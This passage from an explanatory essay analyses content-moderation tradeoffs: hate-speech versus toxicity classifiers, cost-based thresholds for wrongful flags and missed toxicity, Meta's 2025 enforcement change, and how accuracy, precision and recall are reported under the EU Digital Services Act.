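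Tests of hate-speech detection are also poorly suited to finding these misses. HateCheck counts abuse aimed at someone outside a protected group as non-hateful, so a program that flags it makes an error. Hartmann and colleagues followed the same rule when they sorted wrongful flags, and such abuse accounted for between 2% and 9% of each service's wrongful flags. Under this rule, the invented comment that praises Muslim neighbours and calls other readers clowns is non-hateful, and a program that doesn't flag it is scored as correct.

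A site that moves from a toxicity classifier to a hate-speech detector may therefore let more of these comments through even as its test results improve. The comments a commercial service catches depend partly on which of its categories the site uses. Amazon, Google and Perspective have a category for insults, and OpenAI has one for harassment, so a site that acts only on the hate category would ignore scores that might have caught the clown comment.

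The wording of the question has a similar effect on language models. Yue and Vance asked Haiku about posts from Reddit conversations that human annotators had checked for hate speech. It flagged 47.6% of the posts when asked whether each was toxic, but only 14.8% when asked about hate speech. Among posts that the annotators had not marked as hateful, the share fell from 33.1% to 5.8%. Many of the posts that Haiku flagged only as toxic may have been ordinary insults, which are toxic but not hateful.

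Someone could now check fairly easily how often Haiku misses supportive toxic comments, because Yue and Vance have released its labels for all 1.25 million comments, and many of those comments also have identity labels in the archive. People would still have to read comments to find the supportive toxic ones. They could then compare Haiku's miss rate on these with its rate on other toxic comments that use "you" about as often. Haiku's overall miss rate is 35%, so even a hundred or so supportive toxic comments would be enough to reveal a miss rate as high as the 75% that Yu and colleagues found in their slice.

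## Choosing between wrongful flags and missed toxicity

Whichever system replaces Perspective, a site still has to decide how many harmless comments it will flag to catch one more toxic comment. It may make this choice without noticing, because wrongful flags and missed toxicity can look equal when they are not.

### Equal counts, unequal rates

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a RoBERTa classifier on 20,000 comments from CivilComments and tested it on 4,000 others. It wrongly flagged 118 comments and missed 120 toxic ones. Because these numbers are almost the same, Dhara and Sheth conclude that the classifier leans toward neither error.

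But only 316 of the test comments were toxic. The classifier missed 38% of those and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the other 3,684, so its error rate was about twelve times as high on toxic comments as on harmless ones.

The equal counts of wrongful flags and misses mean only that the classifier flagged about as many comments (314) as the raters called toxic. The balance also depends on how common toxicity is. On comments that mention homosexuality, where toxicity is more common, the same error rates would produce nearly five misses for every wrongful flag.

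A harmless comment had a 3.2% chance of being wrongly flagged, which is the figure that matters to its writer. For a moderator who reads all the flagged comments, the relevant figure is the 38% of them that were harmless.

### A threshold from two costs

A site can calculate its threshold from how bad it judges each error to be. Let C_over be the harm of a wrongful flag and C_under the harm of a miss. Suppose the score p is calibrated, meaning that 30% of comments scoring 0.3 are toxic, and likewise for every other score.

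Flagging a comment is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. Passing it is a mistake with probability p and has an expected cost of p × C_under. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_over < p × C_under

which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If a wrongful flag and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful flag, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. Of five comments scoring 0.2, one is toxic on average, so flagging all five produces four wrongful flags and passing all five produces one miss, which is equally bad. If a wrongful flag is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.8.

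The rule also works in reverse. A site that uses a threshold of t is treating a miss as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a wrongful flag. A site that leaves its threshold at 0.5 is therefore treating the two errors as equally bad, even if nobody there has compared them.

Many scores aren't calibrated, though. Duchêne and colleagues trained their classifiers after removing 90% of the comments without any toxic label, which multiplied the odds of toxicity in the training data by ten. A score of 0.5 from a classifier calibrated to such data corresponds to a probability of only about 0.09 on ordinary comments. Training to improve performance on the group where a classifier does worst can distort scores in a similar way, so a site should check the scores against its own labelled comments before applying the rule.

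### When no threshold helps

The invented scores below are calibrated and cover 1,000 comments, 80 of them toxic.

| Score | Comments | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 0.30 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| 0.01 | 700 | 7 | 693 |

Suppose that a miss costs 4 and a wrongful flag costs 1.

| Threshold | Toxic comments caught | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | Total cost |
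|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54 | 26 | 16 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 63 | 17 | 37 | 105 |
| 0.04 | 73 | 7 | 227 | 255 |

As the rule predicts, 0.2 does the least total harm of the three thresholds. Now suppose that one of the toxic comments scoring 0.05 defends gay couples and calls the reader a buffoon. To catch it, the site has to lower its threshold to 0.04, which catches ten more toxic comments and flags 190 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 19 times as much harm as a wrongful flag. Many of the 190 would probably be harmless comments in support of gay couples, since a classifier tends to give similar comments similar scores.

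A better classifier could avoid most of this cost. Suppose it gave a score of 0.4 to 20 of the 200 comments, eight of them toxic. With the threshold still at 0.2, the site would catch eight more toxic comments and wrongly flag twelve more harmless ones, and the total cost would fall from 105 to 85. To do this, the classifier would have to raise a comment's score for the word "buffoon" even when the words around it are friendly.

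A separate, lower threshold for supportive comments might also help, if a program could recognise them. If the scores are accurate, 5% of the supportive comments scoring 0.05 are toxic, and a separate threshold gains nothing. But if 25% are toxic, the score is badly calibrated for these comments, and given the relative harms above, the site should flag them all. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for the slice that Yu and colleagues found.

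### Who bears each error

Wrongful flags and missed toxicity harm different people. Wrongful flags fall partly on people who are discussing their own identity. One of the classifiers in WILDS wrongly flagged 24% of harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people. At that rate, someone who wrote ten such comments would have a 94% chance of at least one being flagged, if the errors were independent. The digital-rights organisation EFF (2025) pointed to reports that Meta's moderation mistakes had included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content.

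When a classifier misses an insult, the person insulted is harmed. In a comment defending a minority, that person is often an opponent of the group or just another commenter. If the praise itself is toxic, as when a comment calls Asian children "naturally obedient", the group's own members have to read it.

Lowering the threshold to catch insults made in a group's defence would mostly protect people outside the group, but it would also wrongly flag more comments by the group's supporters and members. Lowering it to catch condescending praise would protect members of the group, but it would also wrongly flag more of their own comments.

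Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, links catching more violations to people's right to a safe experience online, and making fewer wrongful removals to their freedom of expression. The cost rule requires a ratio between the harms of missed violations and wrongful removals but doesn't determine it. A site has to decide whether, for example, an insult aimed at someone who has just attacked gay people matters as much as any other insult.

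### Review or removal

A wrongful flag does much less harm if it only sends the comment to a human moderator. The writer may face a delay and the moderator loses a little time, but the comment isn't deleted.

A site that can both remove comments automatically and send them to moderators needs two thresholds. Suppose that a comment is toxic with probability p, that moderators always decide correctly, and that the losses are 5 for a miss, 10 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a review. Review has a lower expected loss than passing the comment when 5p is more than 0.5, so when p is above 0.1. Automatic removal has a lower expected loss than review when 10(1 − p) is less than 0.5, so when p is above 0.95. The site should pass comments with p below 0.1, remove those with p above 0.95 and have moderators review the rest.

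With the invented scores, moderators would read 100 of the 1,000 comments and find 63 of the 80 toxic ones. They would still miss the comment about the buffoon, which scores 0.05. To reach it, they would have to read 300 comments, which is worthwhile only if a review costs less than 0.25.

Moderators also make mistakes. In Yue's comparison, a single rater judged acceptable about 40% of the comments that most other raters called toxic. A toxic comment that speaks well of a minority group could easily get past a tired moderator who agrees with it.

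The largest platforms rely mainly on automatic removal. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, and according to Social Media Today, automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content without human review. Shopifreaks (2026), an e-commerce newsletter, reports 104 million removals and an automated share of 94.1% for the first half of 2026. By then TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, about 41% fewer than in October 2024.

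### Meta's choice in 2025

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025) that filters on Facebook and Instagram would need "much higher confidence" before removing a post. Meta would use the filters only for illegal content and severe violations, and would deal with milder violations only after someone reported them. Zuckerberg called this a tradeoff in which "we're going to catch less bad stuff" but remove fewer innocent people's posts.

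Under the cost rule, Meta raised its threshold because it had come to consider wrongful removals worse, relative to misses, than it had before. Zuckerberg didn't say how much worse. Relying on user reports also affects which toxic posts stay up, since nobody reports an insult if everyone who reads it agrees with the writer.

Meta relaxed some of its rules at the same time, including restrictions on what people may say about immigration and gender. Ortutay (2025) reported the change to the hate-speech rules in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*. Some posts that would have violated the rules in 2024 therefore no longer count as misses.

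Meta has since published figures on both errors, though the measures differ. For wrongful removals, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that US mistakes had dropped by more than 75% on a weekly basis. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) then gave the first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. The closest figure for misses is prevalence, the share of viewed content that breaks the rules. The table covers only violent and graphic content on Facebook. It also draws on Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

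| Period | Wrongful removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | No figure | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | Mistakes halved | 0.09% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Precision over 90% on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Steady, apart from a bug that briefly more than doubled them | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

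A platform that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement is no better, so the drop in mistakes alone doesn't show that Meta's judgement improved. If a platform goes from 1,000 removals with 100 wrong to 250 with 25 wrong, its mistakes fall by 75% but its precision stays at 90%. Social Media Today made this objection, adding that Meta was acting on far less bullying and harassment and finding less of it before users reported it. Meta published no worldwide precision figure from before the change, so outsiders can't tell whether its removals became more accurate.

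Meta's mistakes can also look large or small depending on whether they are measured against removals or all posts. In the third quarter of 2025, about one removal in ten was wrong, but wrongful removals made up less than one in every 1,000 pieces of content posted. The second figure is low mainly because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post. With hundreds of billions of posts in a quarter, even that low rate could mean a very large number of wrongful removals.

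The prevalence of violent content on Facebook roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and mid-2026. Meta attributed the first rise partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes, which is the clearest sign in these figures that reducing wrongful flags let more harmful content through. It attributed the rise in the third quarter of 2025 largely to changes in how reviewers label samples, and the 2026 rise to world events. It also planned to start using AI to measure prevalence in 2026, so the later figures may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Meta said prevalence in most other categories stayed about the same, although bullying and harassment on Facebook rose in early 2025 and again in the third quarter.

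Some critics expected much worse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and bullying. This was a projection from the policy, made two months after Meta announced it. The figures Meta has published since can't really test the projection because they measure prevalence, which can stay flat while a platform misses a larger share of violations if people post fewer of them or the rules now cover less.

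### What platforms must report in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must break these figures down by language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) set out a common template with separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is normally the share of all violations that a system catches, so a system with 52% recall misses 48% of them.

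Platforms now formally have to count misses, but the regulation doesn't define recall or specify how platforms should look for violations their systems overlooked. The largest platforms' first reports using the template covered the second half of 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the results from eight of them in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

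The last column of the table is calculated from their published figures. If v is the share of items in a platform's test set that broke its rules, misses make up v × (1 − recall) of all items, and wrongful flags make up v × recall × (1 − precision)/precision. These two shares add up to 1 − accuracy, so the published accuracy, precision and recall determine v.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
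|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | Roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | Roughly 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No value fits |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

The platforms evidently didn't measure the same thing. TikTok's figures are consistent with each other only if almost everything in its test set broke the rules, unlike ordinary content. Its recall is also identical to the share of violating content that its automated systems handled without human review, 93.8%. TikTok therefore seems to have reported the share of the violations it found that software removed alone, which would not count violations nobody found as misses.

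Facebook's 52% looks worse but is probably more informative, because the implied test set is closer to what people post. YouTube's figures fit a system that removes almost nothing automatically when only about 1% of items break the rules. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe one set of items, so they may be averages over several systems.

These calculations are rough because platforms rounded their figures and some may have combined many classifiers, but ranking the platforms by recall would still be a mistake.

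The breakdowns are also inconsistent. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. LinkedIn covered 22 and X seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The template has no field for error rates by identity group, so even a complete report would not show how often a platform's systems miss toxic comments that support a minority, or flag harmless ones that mention it.

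Other figures published under the law are counts. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents almost 50 million reversals of decisions about users' content or accounts as a success. But eight platforms recorded 630 million moderation decisions in the second half of 2025 alone. The number of reversals also depends on who appeals. Davy points out that many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal, and that some groups appeal more than others.

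Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms under the same law, provides some independent evidence on both errors. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The table includes only cases in which the centre's staff could see the content and compare it with the platform's own rules.

| Type of content | Left up, and the centre disagreed | Removed, and the centre disagreed |
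|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) | 35 of 77 (45%) |
| Harassment and bullying | 29 of 79 (37%) | 17 of 40 (43%) |

People bring disputes when they already think a decision was wrong, so these percentages are not the platforms' error rates. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the cases about content left up. The harassment row is closer to the insults in supportive toxic comments. In that row, the centre disagreed with the platforms about equally often whether they had removed the content or left it up, though there were few cases. YouTube comments may be hard to bring to the centre at all, because the company maintains that comments fall outside the law.
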